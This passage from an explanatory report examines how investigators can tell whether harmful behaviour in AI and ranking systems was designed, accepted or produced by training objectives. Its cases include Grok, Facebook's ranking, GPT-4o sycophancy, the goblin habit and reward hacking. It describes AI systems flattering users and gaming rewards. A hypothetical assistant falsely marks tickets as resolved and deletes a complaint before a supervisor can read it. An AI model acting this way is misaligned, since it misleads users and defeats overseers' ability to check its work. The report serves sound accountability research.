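Common Dreams quotes an advocate who denied that the behaviour was an oversight and called the chatbots "a system designed to normalize inappropriate interactions with minors". The published passages are good evidence that someone at Meta knowingly permitted such conversations, but much weaker evidence that anyone intended to normalise them. Common Dreams also reports that ParentsTogether Action had warned about the chatbots' potential harm to children four months earlier. Whether that warning adds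 to the evidence of knowledge depends on who at Meta received it.

### Three Grok episodes in 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok caused three controversies in 2025 that looked alike from outside, because each time it seemed to be pushing somebody's politics. The evidence of design was very different in each.

In May, Grok kept bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa after someone edited its system prompt. IT-Online quotes xAI's statement that the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the person who made the edit bypassed the existing review process. Neowin (2025) notes that xAI did not disclose the person's identity.

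The text called for the behaviour, so whoever wrote it almost certainly acted on purpose. Whether the company did too depends on who the unnamed writer was and who else knew. A junior employee acting alone would have made an unauthorised change. If a senior manager had asked for the edit, it would be unauthorised only in the sense that it skipped a formal step.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, as The Decoder points out. By May, then, the company had reason to know that one person could alter the prompt without effective review. This is evidence of negligence, and perhaps of recklessness, in how xAI controlled its prompts, even if its account of the edit is entirely true. It responded by publishing the prompts, promising stricter checks and setting up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

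On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies to users of X, the social network. xAI said in an apology that an update had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. One line described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another had it reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had identified the lines responsible through ablations (removing parts of the instructions and checking what changes).

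If xAI's account is right, the lines were a contributing cause, but none of them instructed Grok to be antisemitic. An instruction to match a post's tone produces hateful replies when the post is hateful. The text is therefore evidence that someone designed Grok to be blunt and to imitate users. To find out whether xAI was reckless about the result, investigators would need to know whether anyone had tested those lines on extremist posts or warned about them.

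The reappearance of old instructions explains only part of what happened, because xAI evidently wanted political incorrectness within limits. Grok 4, which xAI launched a day later, had a prompt that also encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, according to *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views*.

In the third episode, Grok 4 looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, who owns xAI, when answering some questions. When Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about the same conflict and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views. The Decoder reports that Grok also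 looked up Musk's views for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

The system prompt called for sources representing all sides of a controversy and contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok had information about who built it and who owned the company, and so looked up the owner's opinion when someone asked for its own. He found that the result could change if he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported. In a statement on 15 July, which Willison quotes, xAI gave much the same explanation and said it had adjusted the prompts. The company's agreement is only modest confirmation, because Willison had already published his guess.

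An investigator with access to the model could test the guess by running copies with a prompt that says an invented company with an invented owner built the assistant. If the model then searched for the invented owner's posts, it would have a general habit of deferring to whoever owns it. If it still searched for Musk's, the investigator would have reason to examine the training examples about him. Changing the prompt may stop the searches under either explanation, so xAI's fix doesn't show where the habit came from.

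The missing instruction makes it less likely that xAI deliberately designed the Musk searches, but does not rule it out. The date when xAI knew about them is clearer. If xAI had understood the habit in July and kept it, the behaviour would have been designed from then on, however it began.

### Keeping a proxy after learning of its harm

A company may choose a proxy for a good reason and later discover that it does damage. In January 2018, Facebook changed the ranking of its News Feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Its stated aim was to strengthen ties between friends and family.

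Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe Facebook's scoring in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. The score was a proxy for meaningful contact, but people also write long comments when they are furious.

Facebook's own researchers wrote in internal memos that the approach had unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards more negative messages. Staff proposed removing the boost for posts that the system predicted would spread through long chains of reshares, and Facebook did so for civic and health topics in 2020. But according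 to an internal note, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not want to go further if it meant a material loss of the interactions the company was measuring.

This is good evidence that Facebook knew about the problem, because it includes a warning, a proposed fix, a person with authority and a reason for declining, but it is poor evidence that Facebook wanted misinformation. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed and that its ranking change had not caused them. That is a reasonable objection to blaming Facebook for political division as a whole, but it doesn't address the researchers' narrower claim that this proxy favoured harmful posts.

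Facebook's change to the weight of the angry-face reaction came close to a removal test. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook had given emoji reactions five times the weight of a like from 2017. A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse. In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that their overall activity did not fall.

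The weight on anger had therefore contributed to the harm without measurably increasing overall activity. This makes it less likely that Facebook kept the weight to profit from anger, but it also removes the excuse that a fix would have been costly. Other changes around the same time may have affected the result. The documents also came from a leak by a former employee, Frances Haugen, and may omit reasons that executives discussed elsewhere.

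### The trials over addictive design

American courts began hearing evidence about this kind of decision in 2026. In the first individual case to reach trial in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as KGM claimed that Instagram and YouTube had made her addicted as a child and worsened her mental health. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and argued that the companies knew these features harmed children.

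The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs focused on design features to get around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects companies from liability for what their users post. The jurors had to disregard the content the user in the case had seen.

Meta argued that the plaintiff's difficulties had other causes, including a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube compared itself to television and presented data showing that she had watched its short-video feed for an average of one minute a day. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that she had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, not the sole cause.

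In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, it also found that the companies knew their platforms could have adverse effects on minors but did not give adequate warning. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It awarded $6 million in damages, including $3 million in punitive damages because the jurors decided that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". The jurors were not unanimous.

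Under California's civil code, malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety, so a jury can find malice without deciding that anyone wanted to injure the plaintiff. The verdict is therefore evidence of knowledge or recklessness about the risk, but it doesn't establish whether anyone's purpose was to cause harm.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design caused harm independently of its content. Both companies have appealed. Meta says the case is an attempt to bypass Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech.

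Thousands of similar lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies are still pending. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026) and later reports show that several others came close to trial but ended in settlements.

| Case | Position by early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| KGM against Meta and YouTube | $6 million verdict, both companies appealing |
| New Mexico against Meta, over the sexual exploitation of young users | Jury and judge ordered more than $940 million, and Meta plans to appeal |
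| Nearly all other states against Meta | Settlements in August worth up to $18 billion over ten years |
| Second Los Angeles case, against four companies | All four settled, Snap last, on 2 November |
| Next test trials in California | Due to begin in March 2027, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers |

Settlements leave outsiders with less evidence. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that they spare executives from testifying and keep internal documents from becoming public. A settlement is also not an admission, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Sources close to Meta told the news agency AFP that the company had settled the second Los Angeles case for business reasons.

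### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Cases about chatbots are at a much earlier stage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the claims in eight of the first dozen lawsuits against OpenAI that a San Francisco court consolidated. Five concerned deaths. The lawsuits show that a negligence claim can include an accusation of deliberate conduct. In four cases, the plaintiffs claim OpenAI was negligent because it broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. In one of those four, they also allege manslaughter.

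By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Matthew Bergman, a lawyer involved in the cases, says chatbots prioritise emotional intimacy over safety because of "deliberate design decisions", which he also calls reckless. The two claims are compatible, because a company can deliberately choose an intimate tone and be reckless about how that tone affects vulnerable users.

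OpenAI disputes the claims. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that, in the case over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, the company attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict liability, the rule that a company can be responsible for a defect in its product however careful it was. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) observes that courts have typically treated software as a service. If they do so here, the families will have to rely more on what OpenAI knew and how carefully it acted.

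In an earlier case against another company, Character Technologies, the court let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed. Mondaq reports that the parties then settled before any decision on whether those claims were right.

One lawsuit uses OpenAI's published rules as evidence that the company chose how strictly to limit medical advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, claim ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication and that this led to her death. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, has a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text, which users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to write a firm rule and should have written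 one for medication.

The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI chose different levels of protection for the two subjects. But it may have had a defensible reason, since a ban on discussing medication would also block useful answers. To show that OpenAI knew of this danger, the family would need tests, complaints or staff warnings about users who stopped taking prescribed drugs. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

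*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight lawsuits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and they cite whistleblowers who say the company should have known about the dangers. They also allege that OpenAI intended the flattery and imitation of human emotion in some models to build dependency. OpenAI called the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o an unwanted result of changes that had looked beneficial. Records of what its staff measured before and after each release could help decide between these accounts.

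### Does keeping a known harmful proxy mean intending the harm?

People who answer yes argue that once Facebook's managers had read the research, keeping the ranking meant choosing its effects too. Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) describes results that a person foresees but doesn't aim at as "obliquely" intentional. American tort law partly supports this view. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, treats a person as intending a harm if they are substantially certain that their conduct will cause it.

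The opposing argument is that designers do not intend a side effect they foresee, because it plays no part in their plan. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman points out that people who intend a result will look for another way to achieve it if their first attempt fails. Facebook's managers would hardly have looked for new ways to spread misinformation if a better filter had removed it. The *Restatement* itself warns against stretching substantial certainty too far. Someone who commissions a tall building can confidently predict that some workers will be injured, but does not intentionally injure them. Car manufacturers likewise foresee road deaths without intending them.

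A company that refuses a cheap repair deserves blame, because a responsible builder takes precautions. The refusal is weaker evidence that the company intended the harm, since a person can behave inexcusably towards a harm they would prefer to avoid.

Whether the designers relied on the harm depends largely on whether the harm itself raises the proxy. At Facebook, misinformation was largely a by-product of rewarding comments and reshares. Compulsive use is different if the company measures time spent, because a teenager who can't stop scrolling raises the figure directly. Similarly, tickets at the refund shop close faster because customers give up, so a manager who understands this and keeps the grader for its closing rates is relying on the harm, even if he never says so.

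Investigators can measure how much of the gain came from the harm. Suppose the new grader raised the number of tickets closed within an hour by 1,000 a week. If 900 of those tickets came from customers who were owed refunds and didn't get them, most of the gain came from the harm. If only 50 did, the shop could have fixed the fault and kept nearly all of the gain. A manager who had seen the first result would find it hard to call the lost refunds a side effect.

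A written finding can establish designed behaviour without settling whether knowingly accepting a harm counts as intending it. For example, "The manager knew from March that customers were losing refunds, and kept the grader" is enough on either view. Investigators should reserve the word "intended" for cases with evidence of purpose, because it adds a disputed claim.

### What the records can miss

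Designers may have intended or accepted a behaviour even if investigators find no written instruction for it. A manager can give the order in a meeting, or ask for a result and avoid asking how the team will achieve it. Investigators can look for indirect evidence, such as bonuses, a sudden change in targets or a request to stop measuring something.

Training choices may leave even less text. Suppose a developer compares two checkpoints, notices that users talk longer to the one that flatters them, and releases that one. The developer has chosen the flattery without anyone writing an instruction for it, and the only record may be a line with a version number. The useful evidence is the comparisons the developer saw when it chose, so investigators should ask what the rejected versions were like.

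Companies also gain from calling a decision an accident, because an error sounds easier to forgive than a policy and can mean smaller damages. Plaintiffs have the opposite incentive, since proof of conscious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages and Section 230 gives them a reason to blame a harm on design. Investigators should check for the evidence they would expect under each explanation. If Meta's passages about children were an error, the drafts should show that they were added without discussion. If an xAI employee acted alone in May, the logs should show one user account bypassing review, and messages from colleagues should show surprise.

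A company that studies the effects of its products creates evidence against itself. Facebook's researchers documented the harm, and their memos now support a finding that the company knew about it. A competitor that never looked would have fewer incriminating records, though its products might be worse. When a company's records contain no warnings, investigators should therefore ask which tests comparable companies were running at the time, and whether anyone at the company proposed such tests and was refused.

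## Testing whether the training objective rewarded the behaviour

A company's records can show what its staff wanted, but training reinforces whatever behaviour the grader scored highly. A developer that wanted its assistant to give fair refunds may still have trained it with a grader that gave fair refunds lower scores.

If a flawed objective caused the harm, the grader used in training should score the harmful replies above harmless ones. The behaviour should increase as training with that grader continues. A copy of the model trained without the faulty part of the score should show less of the behaviour.

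### A reward that pays for flattery

Suppose a developer scores every reply with the formula

*reward = accuracy + w × approval*

where accuracy and approval each run from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight on approval. A user asks the assistant about a weak business plan. A candid reply has an accuracy of 0.9 and an approval of 0.55. A flattering reply has an accuracy of 0.7 and an approval of 0.85.

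The flattering reply scores higher when 0.7 + 0.85*w* > 0.9 + 0.55*w*, which simplifies to 0.3*w* > 0.2, or *w* > 2/3.

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Candour |
| 0.5 | 1.175 | 1.125 | Candour |
| 2/3 | 1.27 | 1.27 | Neither |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.55 | Flattery |

A developer who raises the weight from 0.5 to 1 may only want a friendlier assistant. The formula has no explicit term for flattery, so someone who reads it without using it to score any replies could easily miss the problem.

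Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Suppose the weight starts at 0.4, one team adds a reward for users' ratings that raises it by 0.2, and another team makes a change with the same effect. Either change alone brings the weight to 0.6, where candour still earns more reward than flattery, but together they bring it to 0.8, where flattery earns more. Each team can test its own change and truthfully report finding no problem.

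### Scoring replies with the original grader

The grader test is the quickest of the four. Investigators collect harmful replies from the incident and harmless replies to the same prompts, then score both with the version of the grader that the developer used in training. The replies should be similar in length and style, because a grader that gives long answers higher scores might otherwise seem to reward harmful ones. If the reward had several parts, investigators should compare the replies on each part and on the total calculated with the original weights.

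In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) ran a test of this kind on reward models, which developers train to score replies using people's choices between pairs of replies. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models.

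On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average. The graders therefore favoured correction on most questions, and an investigator who looked only at the overall result might have judged the graders sound. Investigators should break down results by type of prompt and report the prompts most like the incident separately.

The meaning of a bad score depends on the grader. If the grader is a program that checks whether code works, a preference for broken code means someone wrote the check badly. If it learned from people's choices, its scores may accurately reflect what those people liked. Raters may choose an agreeable reply because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias toward agreement is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They haven't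 tested this, but it would apply to a chatbot's thumbs-up button, where users rate answers to their own questions.

### Measuring the behaviour across checkpoints

The checkpoint test shows when the behaviour first appeared. Investigators give every saved copy of the model the same prompts with the same settings, sample the same number of replies, and have someone count the harmful ones without knowing which copy produced them. They then mark on the timeline when each training stage began and when the developer added each reward.

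If the refund assistant discouraged refunds in 2% of conversations before reinforcement learning and 40% afterwards, something in that stage probably produced the behaviour. If the rate was already 38%, the grader for closed tickets can explain very little of the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before.

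Such a rise is weak evidence about *which* reward was responsible, because many things change together during training. Over ten checkpoints, the refund assistant might close tickets faster, write longer replies and get better at French. All three changes would correlate strongly with the number of discouraged refunds, although the better French presumably had no effect on that number.

Timing can help distinguish some of these explanations. If the developer introduced the reward for fast closure halfway through training, the behaviour should start to climb soon after that point. Tracking a similar behaviour that the reward shouldn't affect also helps. But some developers may keep checkpoints only from the beginning and end of a stage, which isn't enough to show when the behaviour started to climb.

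### Increasing the optimisation

In a dose test, investigators optimise harder against the same grader and see whether the behaviour becomes more common. The easiest version, best-of-*N* selection, needs no training. Investigators take a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, have it write *N* replies to each prompt, and keep only the one with the highest score.

Suppose the model in the business-plan example flatters in 20% of its replies. At an approval weight of 1, a flattering reply scores higher than a candid one, so selection keeps a flattering reply whenever there is at least one. That happens 59% of the time with four replies and 97% with sixteen. At a weight of 0.5, selection keeps a flattering reply only if every reply flatters. With four replies, that happens about once in 600 prompts.

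Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. They divided their questions by whether the grader favoured agreement or correction, then increased *N*. Agreement with the user's mistake rose in the first group and fell in the second. This is good evidence that the grader's preference drives the change, because a general side effect of harder selection should have moved both groups in the same direction.

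Training has a similar effect, though it is more gradual. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training with such a penalty multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by

*e^(β × gap)*

where *gap* is the flattering reply's score minus the candid reply's, and *β* is the strength of the optimisation. At an approval weight of 1 the gap is 0.1. A model that began by flattering 20% of the time would flatter about 40% of the time at a strength of 10 and 83% at a strength of 30. If the weight were 0.5, the gap would be −0.05 and flattery would fall to 13% and then 5%. A model that never flattered to begin with would have odds of zero, and multiplying them would change nothing.

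Strong optimisation can favour a behaviour even when its average score is lower than the alternative's. For example, half of a model's replies might be candid and all score 1, while the other half flatter, with 95% of those scoring 0.7 and 5% scoring 2. The candid replies have the higher average. If the highest-scoring of ten replies is selected, it is a flattering one only 22% of the time, so the grader appears to discourage flattery. With a hundred replies, the figure rises to 92%, because at least one of the rare high-scoring replies is usually among them. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, so investigators should look at the highest scores as well as the average, and test at about the optimisation strength the developer used.

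A dose test should also measure the quality that the proxy stands for. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) builds on a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that as optimising the proxy moves a model further from its starting point, true quality first rises, then levels off or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the gap between the proxy and true quality grows predictably. An investigator who plots both curves can see whether the developer stopped training before or after they separated.

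Where they separate depends on how much data trained the grader. Aouad and colleagues derive a rule in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

*√min(log M, K)*

where *M* is the number of comparisons between replies that the grader learned from, and *K* measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Once *K* passes log *M*, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks making the model worse. More data helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log *M*, from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data allows about twice the movement.

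The experiments fitted the rule well, including when random noise had reversed about a third of the preferences. But a large reward model stood in for human judgement, so the results show how smaller graders fail to match a larger one. They don't give an exact safe limit for a real product, but they do give investigators a reason to ask how many comparisons trained the grader and how far training moved the model. A flawed objective is more plausible if the grader was trained on few comparisons and training moved the model a long way.

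### Retraining without the suspected reward

The most direct test is to retrain two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, on the same data in the same order, one with the suspected reward and one without it. If only the copy trained with the reward develops the behaviour, the reward was a contributing cause.

Deleting a reward can distort the comparison because it lowers the total reward, so the copy trained without it may change less during training and show less of *every* new behaviour. Investigators can reduce this problem by comparing the copies after both have changed by the same amount. They should also train each version more than once, since training involves chance.

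In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) ran an unusually clear test of this kind on a system that American hospitals used to choose patients for an extra-care programme meant for people with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, and the hospital studied automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%.

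At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Yet the algorithm predicted cost, as it had been trained to do, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, so a sick Black patient could get the same score as a healthier white patient.

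The researchers then trained three new predictors by the same method on the same hospital's data, changing only what each had to predict.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
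| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which was also sicker overall. Since the method and data stayed the same, this is strong evidence that using cost as the target caused much of the disparity. None of the predictors used race as an input.

The study's best-known figure comes from a separate simulation of an algorithm with no health gap between Black and white patients. The researchers repeatedly replaced the healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, which raised the simulated share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained model achieved this increase, so the figure measures the size of the problem rather than the effect of fixing the algorithm.

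The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, keeping everything else the same, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. The original target, cost, was convenient and an industry standard, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone chose it to disadvantage Black patients.

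Obermeyer and colleagues worked outside the company, but they knew the algorithm's target and had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, a combination outsiders rarely have.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Outsiders with less access can still compare a system's output with what people would have seen without it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it, linger on it or engage with it in other ways.

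The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about the tweets from both sets, mixed together in random order. The table gives the algorithm's effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally varied.

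| What participants reported | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Comparing the algorithm's feed with a newest-first list is more informative than counting angry tweets. People who follow angry accounts will see anger under any system, and the comparison removes most of that effect. Twitter's own experiments had also found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, engagement went up while the value users said they got went down, as expected if the algorithm was optimising a proxy. The pattern doesn't hold for tweets in general, because users slightly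 preferred the algorithm's choices.

The audit can't show which part of the objective was at fault, because the algorithm combined ten predictions and replacing it with a newest-first list removed them all at once. To get closer to a change of objective, Milli and colleagues reordered about twenty tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted to see. The new lists contained less anger and less political hostility. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People's stated preferences may therefore be a poor proxy too.

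The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study also covers only one short period. If the algorithm had already led people to write angrier tweets, those tweets would appear in the newest-first list too, and comparing the two lists would miss that part of the effect.

### Goal misgeneralisation and imitation

A model can learn harmful behaviour in training even though its reward was sound. Take two other histories for the refund assistant.

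In one case, the grader gave points for the correct decision, but every hesitant customer in the training conversations happened to have no right to a refund, so the assistant learned to turn hesitant customers away. This is goal misgeneralisation, because some hesitant customers in the real shop are owed refunds, and the original grader would mark refusing them as wrong.

In the other, the developer first trained the assistant on conversations from a call centre whose staff discouraged refunds. The assistant learned to do the same by imitation, before any grader had scored it.

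| Test | Flawed objective | Goal misgeneralisation | Imitation of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | Scores harmful replies higher | Scores harmless replies higher | Shows no consistent preference |
| Checkpoints | Behaviour grows during reinforcement learning | It grows then too, but shows only in situations unlike the training ones | It is present before reinforcement learning |
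| More optimisation | More of the behaviour | Little change unless the new training penalises the wrong goal | Little change, or less if the grader penalises it |
| Retraining with a different reward | Less of the behaviour | Little change | Little change |
| Retraining on more varied situations | Little change | Less of the behaviour | Little change |
| Retraining without the suspect examples | Little change | Little change | Less of the behaviour |

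These patterns are tendencies, and a real case can show more than one. A model may copy a bad habit from examples, and a grader may then reward it. In that case, the checkpoint test would find the habit early, and the dose test would show it growing.

### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

In a well-documented case, OpenAI suspected that its own training objective had caused GPT-4o's harmful behaviour after an April 2025 update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had begun to praise users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

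The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As in the business-plan example, the weight on approval rose relative to everything else. OpenAI had also seen cases in which the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that this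 was common.

Before the release, OpenAI had examined the model in several ways:

- *Automated tests* of skills and behaviour generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers studying related problems.
- *A trial with a small number of users* suggested that people liked the new model.
- *Expert testers* talked to the model at length. Some said that it felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and flattery was not explicitly raised.

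OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and usage, and the new reward also came from thumbs-up ratings. If people approve of flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will score well on both the trial and the reward. A test for a flawed proxy has to use a measure that the proxy didn't influence, such as whether experts think the advice was sound.

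OpenAI's account of the cause is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Returning to the old version showed that the fault came from the update, but the update contained several changes. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It published no scores for flattering and candid replies, no measurements across checkpoints and no retrained model without the thumbs-up reward. Testing every combination of the three possible causes (the new reward, memory and fresher data) would require eight versions of the model. A smaller first test would be to score old and new replies with the thumbs-up grader alone.

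The account contains little evidence that OpenAI wanted the flattery. OpenAI's published rules for the model discouraged flattery, and the company withdrew the update within days.

### How a playful personality produced goblins

In April 2026, OpenAI described its investigation of its models' habit of mentioning goblins. It combined a grader test with measurements over the course of training, and considered imitation as an alternative explanation.

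The problem first surfaced in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words in its check of the model's verbal habits. Their use had risen, but the team did not pursue it. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found it concentrated among users of the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI reasoned that if the models were only copying an internet trend, the words would have appeared more evenly across users.

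The team then used Codex to compare how each reward had scored the model's replies during reinforcement learning. For the same task, it compared replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies without them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the replies with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

This is strong evidence, but replies that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward might have favoured the playfulness. Investigators could check by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in a reply, leaving the rest unchanged, and scoring it again. If the score fell, the reward favoured the word itself.

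The grader test explained why the model mentioned goblins under the Nerdy personality but not why it did so elsewhere, because the reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. To explain the other mentions, OpenAI noted that they had grown in parallel without the prompt and that some of GPT-5.5's training examples contained goblins. Its investigation also found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

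The history therefore includes both a flawed reward and imitation. An investigator who began with GPT-5.5 and tested only the graders for ordinary conversations might have found no preference for goblins. Searching the examples would have revealed imitation, but the investigator would still have needed the history of the earlier models to learn why the examples contained so many goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The drop shows that the personality's prompt had been bringing out the habit, but gives little evidence of how the model had learned it. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. Making both changes was sensible, but if the mentions stop, nobody will be able to tell how much each change contributed.

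GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid the subject. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in a prompt OpenAI had published a few days earlier. Outsiders who read the prompt before the explanation came out could infer that the company knew about the habit, but they could not trace the habit to a reward.

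### Rewarded cheating that spreads

The goblins spread from one setting to others, but the behaviour itself stayed the same. Rewarded cheating can have more varied effects. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, concluded that a model rewarded for cheating can go on to commit harmful acts that nobody rewarded.

A grader test can't rule out that a harmful behaviour grew out of a different one that the objective rewarded. Suppose the refund assistant found during training that it could earn points by marking tickets as resolved without resolving them. Months later, it deletes a customer's complaint before a supervisor can read it. Investigators run the original grader on that conversation and find that deleting a complaint earns nothing, or even loses points. The deletion may still have grown out of the cheating on tickets, which the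 objective did reward. Investigators who miss this might conclude that the objective was sound and that the assistant had misgeneralised.

A low score for the harmful act is therefore evidence only against a *direct* reward for it. Investigators should next search the training transcripts for other tasks in which the model earned high scores by cheating. If they find some, the checkpoint test can show whether the harmful acts began after the cheating did. A retraining test would then train a copy with the loophole in those tasks closed and everything else unchanged. If the copy stops cheating and also stops deleting complaints, the reward for cheating contributed to both.

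The sequence matters because the repairs differ. Adding a penalty for deleting complaints would address only that behaviour, while closing the loophole might prevent other harmful acts that nobody has noticed yet.

### When the grader is lost or the rewards are mixed

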